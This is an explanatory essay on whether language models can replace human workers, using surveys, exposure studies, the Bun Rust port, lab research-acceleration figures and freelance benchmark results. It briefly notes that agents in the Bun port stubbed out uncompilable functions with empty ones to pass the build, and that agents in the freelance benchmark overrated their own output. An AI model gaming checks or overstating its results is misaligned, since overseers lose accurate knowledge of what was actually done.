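# Can Large Language Models Replace Human Workers? Experience, Judgement and the Evidence from Work

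## What would it mean for a language model to replace a worker?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, including computer code, by predicting what should come next. Such models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as the tools that many programmers now use to write software. Since 2023 economists, engineers and employers have argued about whether these systems can take over people's jobs. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what "replace" means. It can mean that a model can do a piece of work, that it can fill a position, or that an employer needs fewer staff, and people often offer evidence for one of these as if it proved another.

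### How a model becomes an agent

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that an algorithm sets these weights, rather than a person. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more, the network processes an enormous quantity of text and predicts what comes next. When it predicts badly, the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the network would have predicted better. The resulting model can continue almost any document but is not yet much use as an assistant.

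Developers then train the model further on examples of good work in a particular field. They also reward the kinds of answer that human raters prefer and, for mathematics and code, answers that turn out to be correct. Rewarding correctness requires verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose results someone can check easily and reliably. Developers can check a program by running tests, but they have no such test for a marketing plan, which is one reason to expect models to be better at programming than at a lot of other office work.

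A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Computing an answer uses the weights but doesn't change them, so a model that has repaired ten thousand programs for a company has the same weights as on its first day there. Developers do release updated versions, some trained on what went wrong in earlier use, but the improvement comes with the new version rather than during the work.

*Responsible AI in Business* (2026) gives two reasons for not letting a model's weights change on the job. Continuous training is expensive, and new learning can overwrite old, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. This can happen abruptly. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), an experiment with models that update their own weights, a common updating method at too high a learning rate raised the error score on a standard body of text from about 12 to about 21,000. A variant that capped how far each weight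 could move kept the score almost unchanged at the same learning rate. Forgetting of this kind looks more like an engineering problem than an unavoidable limit, but it is still a serious risk for anyone who wants a model to learn at work.

A model in use has a context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a manual page from the company that makes Claude, compares it to working memory. It holds the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and the answer in progress. In Claude models the window holds up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* puts 200,000 tokens at about 500 pages, so a million would be about 2,500 pages. Accuracy and recall fall as the window fills. When the session ends, the contents are lost unless something has saved them. VentureBeat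 quotes Anthropic's engineers as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

By itself, a model only returns text. To act, it needs a scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, instructions, memory and checks. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the usual arrangement and calls the central part of the scaffold the "harness". The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and what to do with it, such as a file to edit or a test to run. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the work is finished or something stops it. A model running in this loop is an agent.

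Long jobs don't fit in the model's context window, so scaffolds summarise earlier steps or have the model save notes to files. Both methods require choosing what to keep before anyone knows what the later steps will need, and a bad choice can make the task fail.

When an agent fails a test, the reason may be the model, the scaffold or when the test was run. The same Anthropic engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early as its context window filled, so they added a workaround to the scaffold. When they moved to Claude Opus 4.5, the problem was gone and the workaround was no longer needed.

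### One engineer's week

Saying that a language model can replace a worker could mean three things. The claim about tasks is that a model can do a given piece of work to a professional standard. The claim about jobs is that a model can hold a position for months, handling whatever the position involves with no more supervision than an employee gets. The claim about demand is that an employer that uses AI needs fewer people.

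Software engineering shows the differences well, because researchers have asked engineers how they spend their time. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026), 21 developers at the software company SAP estimated how they divide a regular week. Writing code took 29% of their time (11.6 hours in a 40-hour week), meetings 17%, debugging 14% and running tests 10%. Smaller activities took up the rest.

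Other engineers spend less of their time writing code. Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 484 developers at Microsoft for *Time Warp* and found that coding took about 11% of the week, slightly less than communication and meetings. Part of the gap probably comes from the questionnaire, which split the week into sixteen activities and counted new features, refactoring and writing tests separately. The survey also took place during a company-wide push on security. Still, both groups spent well under half their time writing code.

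If a model wrote all the code in the SAP week to a professional standard, and nobody needed to check it, the claim about the task would be true, but the engineer would still have 28.4 hours of work to do. If the model also took over the debugging and test runs, 18.7 hours would remain, including the meetings in which people decide what the software is for. A model that writes good code on request is therefore doing only part of the engineer's job. The *International AI Safety Report* made a similar distinction in February 2026. It judged that agents could complete a variety of software tasks with limited oversight, but not the range of complex tasks and long-term planning that many jobs would require. Agents have improved since that assessment.

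In practice somebody does check the code, so part of the time saved on writing it goes to reviewing it. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which surveyed engineers twice, about 80% reported spending less time writing code. Reviewing code was the only activity on which they reported spending more time on balance, and the increase was modest. An engineer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) felt the shift more strongly: "we put a lot of effort into reviewing it". Both findings are self-reported, and they provide little evidence about how many engineers a firm needs.

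Even if an agent could hold an engineer's job for a year, the number of engineers a firm needs would still depend on how much software it wants. A firm with a long list of projects it could never staff might put the agent on those and let nobody go. Something like this already happens with single tasks. Respondents in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of spending on coding agents, described much of their use as work outside their usual tasks, some of which they would otherwise have put off.

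Demand for workers can also fall without a model doing anyone's whole job. If ten engineers whose week matches the SAP figures no longer had to write code, the same amount of software would need only 7.1 of them. If cheaper software then led the firm to order 41% more of it, all ten would have work again, and at 60% more the firm would be hiring. On the Microsoft figure for coding, the same software would need about nine engineers, and 12% more software would be enough to employ all ten again. This estimate is crude because it assumes that the other work grows in proportion to output and that the engineers can share it freely. It could also be wrong if there is a bottleneck task, which limits output however fast the others become.

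Economists call AI a substitute for workers if using it lowers demand for them, and a complement if using it raises that demand. In the SAP example, the same model writing the same code is a substitute if the firm wants 20% more software and a complement if it wants 60% more, so no test of the model's coding could determine which it is.

### What the exposure studies measured

Much of the public argument about AI and jobs rests on counts of "exposed" occupations. An occupation is a category of similar jobs, such as accountant or nurse, and it is exposed if a model can do or speed up many of its tasks. The best-known count comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The paper used O\*NET, a database that divides 1,016 American occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest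 model, separately judged whether a model could cut the time each task takes by at least half with no loss of quality.

A task could get one of three labels. E0 meant no exposure. E1 meant that a model alone would halve the time. E2 meant that a model would do so only with extra software built on top of it. From the shares of tasks with each label the researchers computed three scores for an occupation:

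- α = E1
- β = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- ζ = E1 + E2

If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, two rated E1, four E2 and four E0, its exposure is 20%, 40% or 60%, depending on whether the score gives E2 tasks no weight, half weight or full weight.

The most widely quoted figures use β and put about 80% of American workers in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% in occupations with at least half. Based on human ratings, that second group shrinks to 3% of workers if only the model itself is counted, and grows to as much as 49% if the extra software gets full credit. Better data would not narrow this range much. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) repeated the exercise this November, with seven newer models rating 18,796 pairs of occupation and task. Its largest difference from the 2023 benchmark was in how much credit to give software that nobody had built yet,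 which the paper calls "a choice that no data can settle".

Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure without distinguishing tools that help workers from tools that displace them, so these scores are not forecasts of job losses, and they did not present them as such. Someone must still spend time on a task even if a model halves the time it takes. They also warned that a list of tasks may omit skills that a job tacitly requires, and that most of their analysis would fail if tasks are a poor description of how people work. Daniel Rock, a co-author, told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, that higher productivity could expand demand in some functions, while in others there might not be enough extra work.

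Earlier research on automation had already found problems with labelling whole occupations as automatable. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) reports that Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn examined the mix of tasks within occupations expected to disappear and found that only 9–14% of jobs across the OECD countries were at high risk, well below earlier estimates.

Studies comparing exposure with employment have so far had mixed results. In *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), a comparison across countries, employment grew faster in the more exposed groups of occupations, the opposite of what simple displacement would produce. But the study used only nine very broad groups, one of which puts programmers together with nurses. Within countries, the more exposed groups also did relatively worse in years when an index of AI hiring was high, which could reflect displacement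 or just the business cycle. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of such measures, describes an index by Dominski and Lee that tracks what current models can do. Higher scores on this index were associated with a lower share of people in full-time work. Exposure seems reasonably useful for deciding where to look for effects, but it is a poor predictor of whether they will be positive or negative.

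### An early case for doubt

Some reasons a capable model might not displace staff have little to do with the model. Cappelli, Tambe and Yakubovich described several for managers in spring 2024, in *Will Large Language Models Really Change How Work Is Done?* They pointed out that much of what an organisation knows is in employees' heads, not in any document a model could read. Someone who knows the field has to judge whether the output is good enough. If departments each generate a report that favours their own side, a manager has to decide between them.

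The best point in the MIT Sloan Management Review article is that job losses from higher productivity depend on how employers divide up work. If a typing pool becomes 10% more productive, the firm can manage with 10% fewer typists, because they all do the same work. If an executive's personal assistant becomes 10% more productive, the executive still needs an assistant. The article therefore expected the first cuts among contractors and at large outsourcing companies, where many programmers do interchangeable work. It forecast wide use of models but relatively small job losses.

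The paper discusses models that answer prompts, and most of the organisations its authors had spoken to were only trying them out. Some of its objections are weaker when applied to an agent that can search a company's files and test its own work. The typing-pool argument has held up better because it does not depend on what models could do in 2024.

People who doubt that language models can hold jobs, as opposed to doing tasks, tend to say that models lack three capacities. Experience is what a worker gains by doing the same job for months or years and getting better at it. Judgement is the ability to decide well when no instruction covers the case, often by drawing on tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. Collegial communication is asking, explaining, objecting and keeping others informed so that a group can work together.

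## What is the case that models already do the work of programmers and others?

People who think models can already replace workers usually point to finished work rather than argue about experience or judgement. They say agents now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The agents cost less than that person and don't get tired, and a company can run dozens of copies at once. Most other desk work, they argue, is similar, in that somebody reads documents, works something out and produces a file. They conclude that employers will give that work to agents and employ fewer people.

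The claims about speed and cost are about tasks, and the evidence for them is good, at least in software. Extending them from programming to other desk work is an extrapolation. The conclusion about employers is a prediction about demand for labour, and a finished piece of software can't confirm it.

### Who makes the argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known version of this case for programmers. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that models might be six to twelve months away from doing most, perhaps all, of what software engineers do from start to finish. The longer deadline falls in January 2027. Agents have since done some engineering work that looked out of reach at the time, but the AI companies' own figures don't show the forecast coming true yet. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work in August,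 and in November OpenAI's agents still failed most of the company's harder coding tasks. Still, agents are improving so quickly that programmers would have little reason to feel reassured if the forecast came true some months late.

Anthropic also has a financial interest in the argument. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public, is dated October 26. Two months earlier, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was preparing to tell investors its total addressable market was worth more than $30 trillion. A company's total addressable market is the yearly revenue it would have if it captured every possible sale. Anthropic reportedly reached its figure by counting all the work that AI models could complete, where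 a software company would normally count what customers spend on software. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, told Nolan that the market for such products is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

The number is close to the entire annual output of the United States. The analyst Fred Hickey, who called the claim absurd, put that output at $32.5 trillion. Companies about to go public often publish figures like this. Uber claimed a $6 trillion market in 2019 by counting the distance that people travel by car and public transport worldwide. An addressable market is the revenue a company would earn if every employer who could replace workers with models did so and bought only from that company.

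Customers now spend only a tiny fraction of the claimed market. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, a yearly rate of about $67 billion, or 0.2% of that market. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year. Those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. Firms are not yet paying the company anything close to what they spend on payroll, but this doesn't prove that little substitution is happening, because the work could simply be cheap.

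Anthropic needs that spending to grow. Fried reports computing commitments of $637 billion, while many customers pay by usage and have made no multiyear promise. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) cites press reports that the company is seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. This gives the company an obvious reason to describe its product as a substitute for labour. But in September Amodei also called on the industry to slow down, which would be odd if the forecasts were only salesmanship. Still, most of the evidence that follows comes from companies that sell models or from people who work for them, and they choose which projects to write about.

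### The Bun port

The best-documented case is Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner started it in 2021 in the programming language Zig. Zig programmers must release memory themselves, and Bun leaked memory or crashed when somebody failed to release it or released it twice. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. In May 2026 Sumner had Claude translate all of Bun, 535,496 lines excluding comments, from Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, discloses that Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, that the Bun team works there, and that much of the port used a model not yet on sale.

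Sumner first talked with Claude for about three hours about how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote this up as a guide. Agents then worked out how long the memory for every field in every data structure had to last, and recorded this in a second document. Sumner read over both documents and tried the method on three files before using it on all 1,448.

Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at the same time. One copy wrote a piece of code, and at least two others looked for reasons why it was wrong. The reviewing copies saw only the change, without the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume it contained a mistake. Another copy applied the corrections. Together they produced up to 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided among themselves. Then they turned to Bun's existing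 tests. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and after 11 days the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. On one of these combinations, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million checks.

At Anthropic's public prices, the job would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. That works out to $55,000 per engineer-year, not counting Sumner's own time, and an experienced American engineer costs far more. Rewrites by hand also tend to overrun, which a rewrite that takes 11 days mostly avoids. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years because colleagues keep adding features to the old version and the new one has to catch up.

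Sumner's part took few hours compared with three engineer-years, but the port would have failed without it. Minutes into the full run, agents sharing a copy of the code were undoing one another's work, so Sumner had to change the instructions and separate the agents. Later, agents told to get the code to compile put empty functions in place of those that wouldn't. Sumner spotted this and added a rule for the reviewing agents. For most of the 11 days, Sumner monitored the output, usually correcting the process rather than the code. Before merging the result, Sumner compared much of the Rust with the original by eye and confirmed that the tests were running.

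The port introduced 19 known faults that the tests did not catch, all since fixed. In one, a line of Zig carried out a step and checked that it had worked. The Rust line looked almost the same, but Rust removes that kind of check from finished releases, which removed the step too, though the version that developers test with worked fine. In another, an agent had left a temporary value in place, which cut how many file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit.

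On the whole, the port is a success. The new version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version, and Anthropic has shipped it inside its own coding tool since June. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, found signs of the unreleased Bun version in an installed copy of that tool. Sumner's account settles the claim about the task, as far as one case can, because agents did work that would have taken a small team a year.

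The Bun rewrite is much weaker evidence for the claim about demand. Sumner writes that Bun would never have spent a year of three engineers' time on it, and would realistically have kept fixing bugs one at a time. The rewrite therefore didn't take work away from any engineer.

### GitHub's rebuild and the 123 libraries

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, also used AI to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, a November article from Engineer's Codex, reports that the work took about three and a half months and cost about $120,000 in AI use. One engineer led most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that it would once have taken a team a year or two. The result is larger than the original Bun and cost less in AI use, though it took nearly ten times as long.

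In October, Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, which are code that other programs reuse. Unlike tests, which try only some inputs, these proofs cover every input within stated bounds, and a computer checks each step. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Claude had to fix bugs in some of the libraries before the properties were true.

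People have written such proofs for decades, but so slowly that hardly any software has them. The usual example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose verification took 20 person-years. That project proved something broader, that the code does what its specification requires, so it is hard to compare directly with the work on the 123 libraries. Still, the libraries show a model doing work that few specialists can do, with a result nobody needs to take on trust. People choose which property to prove, and if they state the wrong one, even a correct proof will be of no use to them.

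Prices have continued to fall since these projects. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Customers can also pay twice as much to get output two and a half times as fast, which employers can't do with staff.

### What the AI laboratories measure

Rewrites are unusual projects, and a company can choose to publicize the ones that went well. The companies that build models also publish figures on their everyday research, where their staff use agents more heavily than almost anyone. They have a particular reason to watch these figures. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI faster.

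OpenAI has published the most about use. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that the measure is running time divided into eight-hour days. It therefore does not show that agents do three quarters of the research. A researcher who leaves three agents running for eight hours adds three agent workdays, even if the researcher discards all the output. An hour of an agent's time also does not correspond to any fixed amount of a person's time.

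Spending is a slightly better guide, because somebody has decided that the result is worth paying for. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of users went from around $1,000 a day of agent use at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August, which would come to $1.75 million over 250 working days. By November the highest figure was $23,000 a day. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites the summer figures as evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. At these rates OpenAI could hire more people instead, so it presumably thinks that a good researcher with a lot of computing achieves more than several researchers with less. That makes agents look more like a complement to those researchers than a substitute for them, although people OpenAI would otherwise have hired may lose out.

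OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September post behind these numbers, announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". The company defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The post adds that research has many possible bottlenecks, so overall progress will probably not grow as fast as the use of agents. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system.

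An agent that can do one task that takes days may still fail at most such tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports success rates from OpenAI's next update, in November. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of the time on complex coding for inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users. An employer could plan around an assistant that finishes nearly half of its half-day tasks alone, but someone would have to check which ones it had completed. An employer would not keep a person with that record for long, unless the person cost very little and would willingly redo failed work.

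Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads". According to Patel, this share rose from under 1% in February to more than 26% in August. The figure depends on how the company counts a piece of work and what it accepts as leading. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show how much human work has gone. Suppose people led 99 projects out of 100 in February and still led 99 in August. Claude would reach 26% by leading 35 projects, and 34 of those could be additional. The same percentage would also fit a company in which Claude had taken over a quarter of the old projects, which would be a very different outcome for the staff.

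The best evidence on output comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. These details of the method come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

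METR used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled.

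METR also guessed that about 80% of the present acceleration is due to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the explanation. If the guess is right and the causes simply add up, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI raises that to 2 times, an increase of two thirds. The lower estimate of 1.4 gives an increase of about 30%. Either would be a large effect for a tool that barely existed in this form two years ago, though far smaller than the rise in agents' running time might suggest.

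Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic has also been more cautious in public than in private. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document called it plausible that the true figure was above 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted report.

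An outside measurement is still much better evidence than asking staff how much faster they feel they work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey and found that the survey provided little evidence. The sample was small, the questions were poorly framed, and METR's own research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

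None of these measures shows how many people the work requires. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September. If its research moved twice as fast, a company could reach the same point with fewer researchers, or it could have reason to hire more because each one now achieves more, and METR's estimate is consistent with either outcome.

### A medical case

Software and AI research are similar fields, so a case from another profession is useful. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system for medical diagnosis. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases. Both started with only part of each file and had to ask questions and order tests, as a doctor does, before naming the disease.

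On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. This gap is smaller but still large, and it matters more for ordinary work because a generalist would send many of the journal's cases to a specialist.

This is strong evidence that a model can do diagnostic reasoning, including choosing what to find out next, which older tests of medical knowledge didn't cover. But the simulation leaves out a good part of a doctor's job, including noticing that a patient looks worse than the notes suggest, getting a frightened person to mention their drinking, persuading someone to accept a test, and seeing the patient again the next week and learning that the diagnosis was wrong. Each case also has a settled answer, which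 Microsoft needed to score it, whereas staff in an emergency department often have to act while the answer is still unknown.

### Would the same thing work in other jobs?

The three software projects had several advantages that many jobs lack. The old version of Bun already specified in full detail what the new version had to do, and an agent could look at the Zig code where the guide was unclear. The libraries existed before anybody tried to prove things about them. A programmer building a new product has no such reference, and much of the work is discovering that the customer asked for the wrong thing.

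Quick and reliable checking mattered just as much. An agent that makes many mistakes can still produce good work if something catches them and it can easily try again. Bun had its tests and Rust's compiler to catch mistakes, and the 123 libraries had a proof checker. A lawyer who drafts a contract may learn of a bad clause only when the parties have a dispute years later, and an employer waits months to see whether a new manager was a good choice. If 64 agents did work like this, there would be no quick way to tell which draft was best.

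Bun's tests also took work to create. People had built Bun over five years, and programmers commonly add a test after something breaks, to keep it from breaking the same way again. To some extent, a test suite is experience written down in a form a machine can use. The agents didn't need years of work on Bun because the suite and the old code held much of what people had learned in that time. The port is therefore good evidence that lack of experience need not stop a model from doing expert work, but it doesn't show what agents would do in a workplace where the experience is still in people's heads.

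Some other desk work does meet these conditions. A bookkeeper who reconciles two sets of accounts knows that the totals must agree. Moving records between databases and checking that invoices match orders also have clear right answers. Agents should do well at such tasks, and firms that employ many people mainly to do them have reason to use agents. This is less clear for whole occupations, most of which also include work that nobody can check quickly.

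More tasks can also become verifiable. Agents can help write the tests and specifications that a field lacks, and firms can rearrange jobs to make more of the work checkable. Bun now uses a program that continuously feeds random inputs to its code and passes any failure to Claude, which writes a fix for a person to review. Microsoft found a way to score medical diagnoses, which once looked like something only a patient's recovery could confirm. Anyone who argues that agents will stay within today's verifiable tasks has to explain why firms wouldn't do more of this, given what they could save.

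How much a firm gains overall depends on the part of the work that does not speed up. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The SAP engineers described earlier spent 29% of their week writing code. If agents made the coding ten times faster, the engineers would get through their work 1.35 times as fast. Coding a hundred times faster would raise that to 1.40, and instant coding to only 1.41. In calendar days, Sumner's port was about 33 times faster than the year that three engineers would have needed, but a firm cannot expect a similar speedup across its whole business. To get much faster, it also has to speed up meetings, decisions and checking. Reviewing what agents write may become another limit. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further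 over the next year, so the part that limits speed may be smaller in some kinds of work than in others.

An expert was also in charge in each case. Sumner had written the first version of Bun alone and could tell when an agent was avoiding a problem instead of solving it. An experienced engineer led GitHub's rebuild, and OpenAI's agents work under researchers who decide what is worth trying. One such person can now direct work that used to need a team, which threatens the jobs of the rest of the team if the firm has no other use for them. But these cases don't show that a firm could also dismiss the expert, or replace the expert with a manager who has never done the work. A freelance project is a harder test for an agent than any of these, since the client's brief is often the only specification and the client may be the only person checking the work.

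## How much professional work can models finish without help?

The Remote Labor Index is a collection of 240 online freelance projects that AI agents attempt without human help. Each project includes a client's brief and files, and a professional was paid to complete it. In October 2025 the best agent did 2.5% of the projects at least as well as the professional had. By July 2026 the best score had risen to about 16%, so agents still fail roughly five projects in six. The significance of these results depends on what the projects are and who judges the work.

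### How the Remote Labor Index works

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the test in *Remote Labor Index* at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, a site where clients hire people for online work, and bought examples of their past jobs. The freelancers were experienced, averaging 2,341 hours of work on the site. A smaller number of projects came from elsewhere.

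The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. Brand and Burnham (2026) give examples in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI. One client wanted a 3D model of earbuds and five short animations of their features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Another wanted "Singing in the Rain" arranged for specific instruments, which took 30 hours.

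The projects took people more than 6,000 hours and cost about $144,000 in total. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, or about $22 an hour. A few long jobs raise these averages, and half the projects took less than 11.5 hours. The freelancers reported the hours and prices themselves.

An agent gets the brief and the client's files and has to deliver the finished work. Three people separately compare its work with the professional's. They judge whether it satisfies the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

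Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the scores are reliable. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would fail nearly everything. A better reason to believe the first scores is that the agents' work was often bad enough to reject without fine judgement. In roughly 400 evaluations, the judges found poor quality in 46% of the deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had ordered eight minutes. In one set of pictures, a house looked different from one view to the next.

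The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and collecting data from websites. Agents separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, made sound effects for a retro video game and wrote code for interactive charts. The successful projects also tended to be cheaper. The best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, but clients had paid only $1,720 for them, or 1.2% of the amount paid for all the projects.

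The choice of projects affects the score in both directions. The researchers left out work that a judge couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as the server side of a website, and models are best at that kind of programming. They also left out projects that required talking to the client or working in a team, and an agent might do worse on those than on the projects included.

### From 2.5% to 16%

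In the summer of 2026, the two organisations tested three newer models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the projects, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%. The previous record was 4.2%.

Other reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, a newsletter from early July, give Fable 5's score as 16.1% rather than the Center for AI Safety's 15.8%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the testers had finished only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Fable 5 passed 35 of those 218. If it had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%, still well ahead of the other models, and if it had passed them all, 23.8%. The 15.8% figure matches 38 passes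 out of 240, so the testers have probably run the missing projects since.

The rise came partly from better models and partly from the extra time and better tools the testers gave them. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour for each project and few of the programs the work required. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one, and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, which they could operate by taking screenshots, clicking and typing. It is hard to say how much of the improvement these changes explain. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the testers had extended the time limit and installed more software, which suggests that most of the later gain came from the models or from the next change to the scaffold.

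That change was to add a critic. The testers had noticed that agents overrated their own work and rarely looked at it closely. Now one agent does the work and a second reviews it as a demanding client would, by opening the files, taking screenshots and comparing the result with the brief. The first agent then revises its work until the critic is satisfied or the budget runs out. The reviewing copies of Claude in the Bun port had much the same job. The Center for AI Safety found that the loop improved results and that spending more with it produced better work, but it did not publish the size of the effect.

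The models also had different budgets. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could spend up to $50 on a project and Fable 5 up to $150, because Fable 5 costs more per token and would otherwise have hit the limit too often. This is a reasonable way to find out what each model can do, but it is less useful for comparing value for money, since some of Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 may come from its larger budget.

For a client, the cost of failed attempts also matters. Suppose a client tries Fable 5 on every project and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. If the model succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects, its 15.8% success rate and the average fee of $633 mean that the client avoids about $100 in fees per project. An attempt can cost up to $150, so the client saves money only if attempts cost less than about $100 on average, and still has to check every result. Both the fees avoided and the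 cost of an attempt are changing fast. At a success rate of 40%, the client would avoid about $250 in fees per project, more than the cost of an attempt that used the whole $150.

Nobody appears to have published a higher score since July, although Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models. Today's best agents would probably do better than 16%, because many of the projects require using programs made for people, and agents have continued to improve at this. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half as long per task.

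On the freelance projects, the success rate does not fall as the time a person would need goes up, and if anything it rises slightly. This undermines a popular measure from software, where researchers often rate a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need, because longer tasks are usually harder for models. Models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe a piece of music or playtest a fast video game, which a professional does quickly. Even if agents can now do "a day's work" of programming, an architect may be able to infer very little from that about their own field.

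### A fake bathroom and an AI judge

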